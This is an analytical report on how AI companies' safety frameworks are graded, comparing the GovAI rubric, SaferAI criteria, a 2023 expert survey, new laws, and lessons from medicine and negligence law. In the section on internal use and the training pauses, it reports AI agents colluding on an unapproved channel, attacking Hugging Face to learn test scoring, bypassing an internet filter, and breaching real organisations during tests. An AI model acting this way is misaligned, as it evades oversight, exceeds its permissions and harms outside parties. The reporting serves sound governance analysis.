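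Schuett and Anderljung worked on both the survey and the rubric, yet none of the rubric's 21 indicators covers third-party model audits. The two indicators for external scrutiny cover only expert reviews of the framework and audits of how the company implements it. The matching survey statement, on governance audits, had a mean of 1.34, which would fall below a cut-off of 1.5. A company could therefore get an A on external scrutiny without letting any outsider test a model.

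One reason for the gap is that the rubric is deliberately general. It contains no sample commitments, which Alaga and colleagues list as a limitation because a company with a poor grade may not know how to improve it. A grader who thinks model audits are essential can count them under credibility, but the rubric doesn't require other graders to do the same.

### Where the SaferAI criteria came from

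Stelling and colleagues instead wrote specific criteria, which they derived from the framework that Campos and colleagues had adapted from older industries. Three of the six people who produced the assessment had also worked on that framework, so they helped set both the standard and the grades.

Each criterion has a checklist. To meet the criterion on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept, a framework must set a tolerance for each kind of risk. The tolerance could be an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, a number of deaths for biological weapons, or a description of a scenario.

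Stelling and colleagues also cite the 2023 survey, saying that many of their criteria include practices that it found had broad expert support. They don't say in that passage which criteria these are or how much support counts as broad.

Some SaferAI criteria closely match statements in the survey, including those on an internal audit function, a board risk committee and an executive risk officer. But a list built from the survey with a cut-off of 1.5 would have left out all three. SaferAI includes them because other high-risk industries have them.

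The survey supports other criteria only loosely, or not at all. On risk tolerance, 44 of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should publish their views on the risks and benefits of AGI, including the level of risk they are willing to take. A lab could do this in a few paragraphs of prose. SaferAI also grades companies on whether they express their tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the survey's 50 statements was that specific, and none covered a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, which is another SaferAI criterion.

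In both the GovAI rubric and the SaferAI assessment, the 2023 survey supports criteria that came from other sources. This limits the harm if the survey is wrong. The SaferAI criteria also rest on the practice of other industries, so a company can't dismiss them just by attacking the survey's sample or wording.

### Experts as graders

Experts can also do the grading. Helping to write criteria means answering a general question about what good companies do, while grading means reading a company's text and judging whether it is good enough. The experts best placed to help write criteria may be unsuitable as graders. About half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs, which gave them useful knowledge of what labs can do, but as graders they would be marking their employers or their employers' rivals.

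Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their rubric. The first is a survey of independent experts from governments, universities and civil society, ideally more than 20 of them, who give each framework a letter on each criterion and can explain their reasons. The second is a Delphi study with a workshop between the rounds. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may follow the leading experts instead of the best arguments, and a workshop adds to that risk because it removes some anonymity. The third is an audit, in which auditors sign confidentiality agreements, read internal documents and interview staff. They can judge things that aren't clear from a published framework, such as whether the safety team has enough money, but an audit takes more time and the company has to cooperate.

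In the survey version, the organisers would report an average grade for each criterion, which can mislead. If ten experts give a framework a B on credibility and ten give it an F, the average is a D, which nobody chose. Alaga and colleagues recommend also reporting the variance and the reasons for the grades.

Time is a tighter constraint. Grading twelve frameworks on seven criteria requires 84 grades from each expert. At ten minutes a grade, that takes 14 hours, compared with 11 minutes for the 2023 survey. With the 65 SaferAI criteria, each expert would have to give 780 grades, which would take 130 hours at the same pace. Few leading specialists would agree to that, which helps explain why small in-house teams tend to use detailed criteria and outside panels tend to use broad ones.

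One SaferAI researcher first scored three of the groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. They published a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so a company that disagrees can point to the passage in dispute. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third of the twelve. G42 could have scored well even without generous marking, because a company that takes advice from its future graders will naturally write more of what they are looking for.

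The Future of Life Institute uses a panel of outside reviewers to grade companies for its AI Safety Index, which covers much more than safety frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the winter 2025 edition had 33 indicators across six domains. A reviewer who gives one grade for a whole domain has to weigh five or six indicators at once, and two reviewers can reach the same grade for different reasons. But outside reviewers can consider things a checklist misses, and they have no part in the institute's campaigning unless they choose to.

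Broad criteria leave most of the judgement to the grader, while detailed ones move it to whoever writes the checklist. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores well on their 65 detailed criteria to also do well on a broader rubric like GovAI's. A panel of 20 independent experts could test this by grading the same twelve frameworks with the GovAI rubric, without seeing the SaferAI scores. The organisers could then compare the two rankings. If they differed a lot, the panel's written reasons would show which checklist items the experts thought unimportant and what the checklist had left out.

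## The agreed practices compared with company commitments, laws and events

Since the spring of 2023, AI companies have written safety frameworks, lawmakers have passed statutes that refer to those frameworks, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The table compares ten statements from the 2023 survey with these later developments.

The scores come from the SaferAI assessment by Stelling and colleagues. Each is the median of the twelve companies' scores on the criterion closest to the statement. Some of these medians were calculated for this report from the published scores. A dash means no criterion covers the same practice.

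| Practice | Agreed in 2023 (mean) | Median SaferAI score | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 98% (1.80) | – | EU Code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% (1.72) | – | A legal duty in California |
| Emergency response plan | 96% (1.65) | 25% | California requires companies to describe their incident response |
| Pausing if dangerous capabilities appear | 92% (1.61) | 25% | Anthropic dropped its commitment; OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work |
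| Board risk committee | 81% (1.39) | 0% | Part of the White House accord |
| Chief risk officer | 79% (1.38) | 0% | An example in the EU Code |
| Public statement on how the lab makes high-stakes decisions | 87% (1.38) | 50% | California requires companies to describe their governance |
| Third-party governance audits | 86% (1.34) | 10% | Accord includes an external auditor |
| Internal audit team | 86% (1.29) | 0% | An example in the EU Code |
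| Treating internal use like a release | 78% (0.97) | – | California's law covers internal use |

The scores rate documents, so a company can do more or less than its score suggests. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led readers to expect. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they rate version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

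### Who decides and who checks

Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are large listed companies and almost certainly have staff who audit their accounts, but their frameworks give those staff no part in checking how the company handles risks from AI.

Microsoft has the highest score, 50%, because its framework falls under corporate procedures that include an independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the AI risks or only check whether staff had followed the rules. The survey statement was about examining the risks, since it described a team that assesses how effective a lab's risk management is.

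The median for a chief risk officer is also 0%. Only Anthropic scores above 25%, because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions on training and release and oversees the policy. That probably satisfies the survey statement, which required only a senior executive responsible for risk management. An officer who approves a release is badly placed to challenge it independently, and SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% rather than 100% partly because the policy doesn't make clear whether the officer makes the decisions or challenges them.

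OpenAI and Naver each score 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Naver leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign of a board risk committee or a chief risk officer at any lab, so a few companies have since moved in the direction that the survey respondents wanted. No evidence shows that they did so because of the survey.

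Companies do much better at describing how they make decisions than at having a chief risk officer. The survey statements on these two practices had the same mean, 1.38, but the median SaferAI scores are 50% and 0%. Ten of the twelve frameworks also score at least 50% for their rules on who decides whether a model goes ahead. A likely reason for the gap is that a company can describe its existing procedure in a page, while a risk officer with real authority can stop a launch.

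Descriptions can also become less specific. One version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, but the next mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". An outsider can no longer tell from the framework which body to ask about.

On outside audits, G42 scores 90% for promising a yearly external check that it complies with its framework. Anthropic scores 75% for a similar review, about once a year, of whether staff followed the procedures, not whether the procedures worked. OpenAI scores 50% for outside tests of its security and safeguards, which are weaker evidence of the governance audits that the survey described.

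No SaferAI criterion directly measures whether outsiders audit a model before release, a practice that 98% of respondents supported. The nearest one measures whether third parties repeat the company's own tests, and Anthropic has the highest score on it, 50%. Red teaming had equally broad support, but xAI weakened its promise to do it. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it might give vetted red teams fuller copies of its publications.

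### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Lab staff supported pausing less strongly than other respondents (1.4 against 1.9). The median SaferAI score for a policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short is 25%, and no company scores above 50%. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model at its Critical threshold, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta's promise covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI said it "may" shut a system down.

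Anthropic was one of the four companies with 50%. Its original policy said that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). The version that SaferAI scored, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. However, if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, and it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

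Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Firstpost reported that Anthropic said it would no longer hold back training or release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, citing stronger competition and weak regulation. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

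Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has separate sections for recommendations to the whole industry, the company's safety roadmap and its Risk Reports, which outside reviewers examine. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the same sections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

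Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

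Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is also listed among the respondents to the 2023 survey. The ratings are anonymous, so readers can't tell how he answered on pausing. Even if he agreed, that would not contradict his position now, because the statement did not say what a lab should do if its rivals carried on. A respondent could have strongly agreed while picturing all the labs stopping together. The survey therefore supports marking down a company that has no plan to pause, but it doesn't show whether a plan that depends on what competitors do deserves half marks or none.

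The change could alter the SaferAI ranking. The criterion on pausing counts for 3.25% of the total score, so if Anthropic's mark on it fell from 50% to 0% and nothing else changed, the company would lose about 1.6 points and drop just behind OpenAI. But other marks would probably change too, since the new policy adds outside review of the Risk Reports.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

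Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, both it and OpenAI stopped some of their work.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its results) for the models it was preparing to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

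On 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The company said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as web access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

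The pause of 7 August most closely matches the survey statement, because a possible dangerous capability prompted it. The September pause responded to what agents had done and to the failure of the controls around them. A lab can have that problem with a model whose capabilities it considers acceptable, so a grader who looks only for pauses linked to capability thresholds would miss an important case.

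The pauses also show that a company's document may be a poor guide to what the company will do. Anthropic paused some training after removing its promise to pause. But temporarily stopping some kinds of training is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a whole generation of models while competitors continue, which is when the old promise would have mattered most.

### Internal use, ranked 45th of 50

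The statement that labs should treat their own use of a model much like a public release, and assess the risks first, ranked 45th of 50 by mean agreement. Only 3 of 36 people opposed it, but just 10 strongly agreed. Lab staff rated it higher than everyone else, 1.10 against 0.83, so the low ranking doesn't seem to come from companies protecting their freedom to experiment.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less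 to steal the answers.

At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents show that a model can cause harm outside the company before its release, which is the concern behind the statement on internal use. But they are poor evidence that the practice in the statement would have prevented the harm, because the statement's example of internal use was writing code, while the breaches happened during tests. The worst incidents happened during dangerous capability evaluations, one of the practices experts supported most.

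The statement that labs should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for instance by cutting them off from outside networks, fits the failure better. 80% of respondents agreed with it, with a mean of 1.33, compared with 98% for the tests themselves. A grader who gives marks for dangerous capability evaluations should therefore also ask how the company confines a model while testing it.

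Respondents may have ranked internal use low because they thought it unimportant, or because they didn't foresee how companies would come to use their models. The second explanation seems more likely. In early 2023, a model that helped with coding mostly produced text for a programmer to check, so releasing it to a company's own staff would not have seemed very worrying. Respondents would have seen the question differently if they had pictured hundreds of agents acting together.

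Some respondents may instead have disliked the proposed remedy. Treating every internal experiment like a public release would be slow, and respondents who wanted a lighter check for internal use had no way to say so. The ratings can't show which explanation is right.

At the end of the survey, at least one respondent proposed that AI systems working together should communicate in English and that labs should log the messages for study after an incident. A second round, as in a Delphi study, would have shown whether others shared the concern.

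### Practices that became duties or formal promises

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

**California's SB 53** has applied since January 2026. A large developer's framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, governs itself, responds to serious incidents and manages risks from using its own models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Under the survey statement on incidents, which went further, labs should also tell each other.

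SB 53 does not require an independent audit. A company must say how it uses outsiders, but it could comply by describing limited use. The law also requires a company to follow its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The document that graders read may not be the one that California enforces. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded the Responsible Scaling Policy because that policy was more comprehensive.

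**The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI** is more specific about company governance. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, monitoring and checking their management of severe risks, for example to a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit. It also asks for independent outside evaluators to test models, but allows exceptions, for instance if a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

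Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are mandatory. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

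**Illinois' SB 315** deals with independent audits. How it compares with the survey depends on what the auditors examine, because respondents supported audits of models more strongly than audits of governance. An audit of whether a company follows its framework is closer to a governance audit.

**The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 is the newest of the four. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

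The accord would bring a visible change if the companies keep to it. In the SaferAI assessment, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all scored 0% for having a board risk committee and 10% or less for outside audits. Graders can check within a year whether new versions of these companies' frameworks name an outside auditor and a board risk committee.

### Whether the surveys influenced any of this

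Schuett and colleagues suggested that regulators in the US, the EU and the UK could use their survey findings to choose which practices to require. They also noted that the EU's draft AI Act did not explicitly mention an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. All three now appear in the Code, which looks like a success for the survey.

A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the survey's list and the Code could both have drawn on the experience of banks and other regulated companies, which had used these bodies for many years before anyone surveyed AI experts about them. Lawmakers could also look directly at what AI companies were already doing, as the survey researchers had.

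The laws don't follow the order of the ratings either. California's law covers internal use, which ranked 45th, but does not require model audits, which ranked third. Lawmakers following the survey's ranking would probably have chosen differently, but they also had to consider cost and lobbying.

A citation in a drafting document, or an account by someone who helped write the law, would be better evidence that the survey influenced it. Stelling and colleagues cite the 2023 survey to support their own criteria and describe SB 53 and the EU Code, but they do not connect the survey to either text. The survey's documented influence is therefore on the people who grade companies, and a grader should not present these laws as independent confirmation that the experts were right.

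## What expert agreement can and cannot establish

The new laws don't prove that the surveyed experts were right, so a grader who cites those experts has to rely on the agreement itself. Someone who reads that 98% of experts support third-party model audits could come away with any of four beliefs:

1. Experts endorse audits in principle.
2. Audits reduce risk.
3. A company that adopts audits and the other popular practices has done enough.
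4. A company that does without audits is at fault.

Schuett and colleagues designed their survey to test only whether experts endorse the practices. The other three beliefs need evidence of other kinds.

### Whether experts endorse the practice

Agreement from 50 of the 51 respondents is good evidence of endorsement, but Schuett and colleagues ask readers to treat the answers as views on the overall idea of each practice, with the "why", "how" and "when" still open.

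Agreement on a general idea can hide disagreement about the details. Suppose 30% of experts want an auditor who only gives advice, 30% want one who can block a release, and 38% would accept either. A survey about "audits" would find 98% in favour, although each version has only 68% support. A company that hires an auditor without a veto could then cite the 98%, and so could critics who say the auditor needs one.

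The ratings also offer some evidence against one Unjournal reviewer's concern that lab staff endorsed what their employers already did. Pre-training risk assessments received a mean rating of 1.6, although the researchers found no public sign that any lab conducted them. A sharper test would compare how staff at different labs rated bug bounties, which OpenAI had just introduced and Google DeepMind and Anthropic apparently had not. If staff favored their employers' practices, OpenAI staff would have rated bug bounties higher. The researchers cannot run this test because they collected employers' names separately from the ratings.

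Endorsement can also go out of date, as the low 2023 rating for assessing internal use probably has.

### Whether the practice reduces risk

In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 62% and 87% of experts said that audits would reduce risk, depending on the kind of harm. These answers are predictions, and nobody can yet check them by comparing outcomes at companies with and without audits.

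Without data on outcomes, the one respondent who disagreed about audits in the 2023 survey could be right. They might have thought that a clean audit report would encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The majority's prediction deserves more trust if the respondents reached their judgements independently. If 51 doctors all learned a drug's dose from the same faulty textbook, a survey would find near-unanimous support for the wrong dose. The 51 respondents to the 2023 survey also had a good deal in common. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and another four listed the University of Oxford. Many of the 51 will also have read the same papers on AI risk.

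A standard formula estimates how much this matters. Suppose each of n experts estimates how much a practice would reduce risk, and each estimate has an error with variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the summed errors is n × s² from the experts individually, plus n(n − 1) × r × s² because each expert's error tends to move with everyone else's. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average:

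s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of n independent experts would have a variance of s²/n. The group is therefore worth this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 51 experts and r = 0.1, the result is 51 / (1 + 50 × 0.1) = 8.5. The table also shows the effect of recruiting 500 more people from the same circles. The last column applies if a single expert's estimate is typically wrong by 20 percentage points.

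| Correlation of errors (r) | Independent opinions among 51 experts | Independent opinions among 551 experts | Typical error of the 51 experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 551 | 2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 6.9 points |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 11.2 points |

The values of r are only illustrations, because no study has measured r for AI safety experts. The 98% figure isn't enough to estimate it either, because experts would give the same answers whether they were all right or had all made the same mistake.

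If r is near 0.3, surveying 500 more people from the same community would add only about a tenth of an independent opinion, while one outsider who is as accurate as any single member, and whose errors are unrelated to the group's, would add a full one. The bank's head of internal audit, who wasn't invited in 2023, might have been that outsider for the statements on audit teams and risk committees. But a simple average would give her one vote in 52, so the researchers would have to report her field's answers separately.

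### How well AI experts have foreseen developments

Nobody has scored these experts' judgements about safety practices for accuracy, but researchers have scored experts' forecasts of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

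Four of those questions concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests, and one was about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, the experts had given a probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. No single miss proves much, since events with a probability of 8.6% sometimes happen, but both groups had underestimated progress on all four questions.

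Later forecasts were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert on another of the institute's panels expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set has only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast was off by about three problems.

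The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated that one model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The forecasting record is mixed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a forecasting survey for 2025 was about right on AI test scores in aggregate but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. Experts can also overestimate technology, as the 2022 forecasters did with green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide.

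The pooled 2022 forecasts were much more accurate than those of a typical individual, but no better than extending the existing trend. One would expect this if the forecasters shared some errors, because averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was also unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so a grader can't settle a dispute about catastrophe by siding with whoever forecast the tests best.

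Predicting test scores and judging audits are different skills, so a poor record on the first doesn't make the 98% wrong. But the value of a safety practice depends on the models it applies to. Experts who expect slow progress will picture weaker models and probably see less need for precautions against stronger ones. If this bias affected the 2023 answers, it more likely lowered support for demanding practices than raised it.

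### How medicine separates agreement from evidence

Doctors often have to recommend treatments that nobody has tested well, and the organisations that write their guidelines have argued for years about how much weight to give expert opinion. About half of these organisations use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel using GRADE separately rates the quality of the evidence, from high to very low, and the strength of the recommendation, as strong or conditional.

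*Developing clinical practice guidelines* lists the eight factors that decide the rating for evidence. Five can lower it:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that conflict between studies
- evidence from different patients or settings
- imprecise estimates
- signs that researchers published only the favourable results

Under GRADE, three factors can raise an evidence rating: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and reasons to think that the known biases made the effect look smaller than it is. Expert agreement neither raises nor lowers the rating, so if a panel applied GRADE to AI audits, the rating would be the same whether 98% or 50% of surveyed experts supported them.

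Older systems for grading evidence include expert opinion but rank it lowest. The *First Brazilian Consensus on Cholangiopancreatoscopy by the Brazilian Society of Digestive Endoscopy* (2026), on a way of looking inside the bile ducts, reports agreement and strength of evidence separately. The panel counted a statement as agreed if at least 80% of its experts supported it, then rated the evidence on a scale whose lowest level covers expert committees and clinical experience. A grader could similarly describe model audits as "98% agreement, lowest level of evidence", which would make readers much less likely to mistake agreement for proof.

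*The Semmelweis Framework* reports that 42% of the organisations that use GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, still rely on expert opinion when evidence is scarce, although GRADE doesn't recognise it as a separate basis for a recommendation. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* (2024) examined 32 guidelines that allowed expert opinion and found that about 30% of their 1,465 recommendations rested on it or on a level of evidence that included it. Half of these guidelines put expert opinion in the same level as weak studies, so a doctor often couldn't tell whether a recommendation rested on a weak study or only on expert opinion.

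Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *The Semmelweis Framework*, propose to fix this by sorting recommendations into four classes:

| Class | What the recommendation rests on |
|---|---|
| I | Studies that directly compare the options |
| II | Comparative studies of a somewhat different question, such as other patients |
| III | Studies of groups with nothing to compare them to |
| IV | The panel's structured judgement, because no studies of groups exist |

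The panel must first review the evidence. For Classes II to IV, it must also complete a checklist meant to keep its reasoning honest and open. Each recommendation gets its own class, so a panel could place a treatment in Class I and its advice on timing in Class IV.

AI criteria would divide in a similar way. If someone had compared audited and unaudited firms in another industry, the general case for audits might reach Class II, while a rule that auditors need six weeks with a model would remain in Class IV. But the method is new. Nagavci and colleagues developed it by applying successive drafts to 30 published recommendations, and they did not measure how often reviewers chose the same class. Two panels might well classify the same AI criterion differently.

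### Whether the popular practices are enough

Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents whether following the whole list would keep risk acceptable. A person can strongly agree with all 50 statements and still think that a company following them would be dangerous.

Adding up the ratings doesn't show how well the practices work together, because the most popular ones overlap. Risk assessments, dangerous capability evaluations, audits and red teams all depend heavily on testing a model before release, and experts who rate each practice separately don't have to consider whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the four misses a dangerous ability one time in five. If their misses are unrelated, all four will miss it once in 625 cases (0.2⁴). If they all miss it for the same reason, for example because the model hides the ability during testing, all four will miss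 it one time in five.

In the GovAI rubric, by Alaga and colleagues, one indicator of robustness is whether a framework combines several complementary methods, so that one can catch what another misses. A grader judging whether a company has done enough should therefore look for safeguards that would still work if every pre-release test missed a problem. One such safeguard is monitoring released models, which 98% of respondents to the 2023 survey also supported.

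### Whether a company that omits the practice is at fault

Courts have long had to decide when it is careless to leave out a precaution. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather service had broadcast warnings by radio, but the tugs missed them because their masters' private sets were broken and the owner had supplied none. Only one towing line in the trade equipped its tugs with radios.

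In *The T.J. Hooper*, the owner of tugs without working radios could say that most of the industry lacked them too. Hand (1932), writing for the appeals court, rejected that defence. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and held that the courts have the final say on what care requires. By the same reasoning, an AI company can't excuse the lack of an outside audit by pointing out that its competitors have none either.

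A profession's shared view may also fail to protect its members from liability. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State court held that it could find eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though standard practice did not call for routine testing at that age.

But expert agreement isn't enough to prove fault, and Hand had much more evidence than that. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast, so Hand could trace the loss to the missing radio. For AI audits, the corresponding facts are mostly missing. Participants in the 2023 workshop said that the field still lacked good criteria for auditing models, and they listed what a robust auditing system would look like as an open question.

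Hand also limited his ruling to the kind of vessel in the case. Tugs pulling heavy barges on half a mile of line can hardly manoeuvre, so they need warnings that a sturdier ship might do without. The survey statements applied to all AGI labs alike, but leaving out a practice may likewise be a serious fault in a company that trains the most capable models and a minor one in a company whose models lag years behind.

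The expert testimony that impressed Hand came from the masters of other tows, who had heard the morning forecast and put in to harbour that same afternoon. They were impartial, had faced the same weather, and had acted on their opinion at their own expense. The master of the *Hooper* also said he would have turned back, but Hand gave his answer less weight because the lawyer's question had called the broadcast a "storm warning". Survey respondents who agreed that labs should pause when they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities were answering a similar question, whose wording left little room to disagree.

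According to Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis, negligence law already applies to AI developers in the US, and courts consider expert scientific opinion when they judge whether a developer was careful. Courts often treat the violation of a safety law as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A lawyer could put the 2023 survey before a court as one sign of what experts thought reasonable. If the developer were accused of skipping an audit, the defence would ask what the audit would have cost, who could have done it, and whether it would have found the flaw that caused the harm.

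### Why agreement still counts

Expert judgement may be the best evidence available on rare catastrophes, because the outcome data that critics ask for may be impossible to collect. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and audits cut this to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years with audits and as many without. With six companies in each group, the study would take nearly 800 years and require dozens of catastrophes.

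That defence is stronger for the final outcome than for the steps leading to it. Researchers can find out much sooner whether auditors discover flaws that a company's staff missed, and whether the company then changes anything. Neither result would prove that audits prevent catastrophes, but audits that never find anything new probably don't prevent many.

Weak evidence can also justify a firm requirement. *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines*, a review for surgeons who treat children, notes that GRADE allows a strong recommendation on low-quality evidence if the panel is open about its reasoning. This makes sense when a precaution is a small burden and the possible harm is enormous. It is a good argument for requiring a bug bounty or an incident report, but a weaker one for requiring a six-week delay before every release.

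The agreement also included both lab staff and outsiders, who are usually divided in this debate. Schuett and colleagues reported that lab staff agreed with the statements more, on average, than academics or people from civil society did. The figures in their appendix put the three groups much closer together, but neither version shows lab staff agreeing clearly less than the others. Only one person in the whole survey disagreed about audits, so at most one of the 11 named Google DeepMind respondents did. A company can object to the wording of a criterion, but it will struggle to dismiss audits as something only outsiders want when safety specialists in the industry support them too.

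Graders could therefore treat the most popular practices as a minimum that a company must either meet or explain, since the experts may not have been right about every company. A company without outside audits would lose marks if its framework gave no reason, but it could recover some by showing, for instance, that government testers had already examined the model with full access.

The vagueness of the statements is also useful, because it shows which details still need to be worked out. Schuett and colleagues found broad support for increasing outside scrutiny as models become more capable, but said they did not know what this would mean in practice. It could mean larger red teams, a mix of methods or more time. They also found support for dangerous capability evaluations, but left open what a lab should do if it finds such a capability. Standards bodies could start by specifying these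 practices, since few experts doubt that this is worth doing.

### Surveys that would support stronger claims

Researchers who want to know whether a practice works should ask for predictions that they can later check. For example:

> An outside auditor will have six weeks with a developer's next model before its release. How likely is the auditor to report a serious flaw that the developer's own tests missed? If the auditor reports one, how likely is the developer to delay the release?

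After a dozen audits, the researchers could score every respondent. In a similar pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gave 8 experts and 10 superforecasters hypothetical results from tests of AI systems, and asked how much faster AI would progress and how society would change if those results came true. A survey on safety practices could instead ask for the chance of a specified incident with and without each safeguard. Finke describes a question of this form for an expert council on an AI treaty, which would estimate the likelihood of catastrophe with and without the treaty in force.

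The same survey could measure how much experts' errors correlate. The researchers would include perhaps 20 questions whose answers they know but the respondents don't, and calculate the correlation between each pair of experts' errors. They could then use the measured r in the formula. They should also record respondents' employers and training, and publish results by group where this doesn't reveal who answered.

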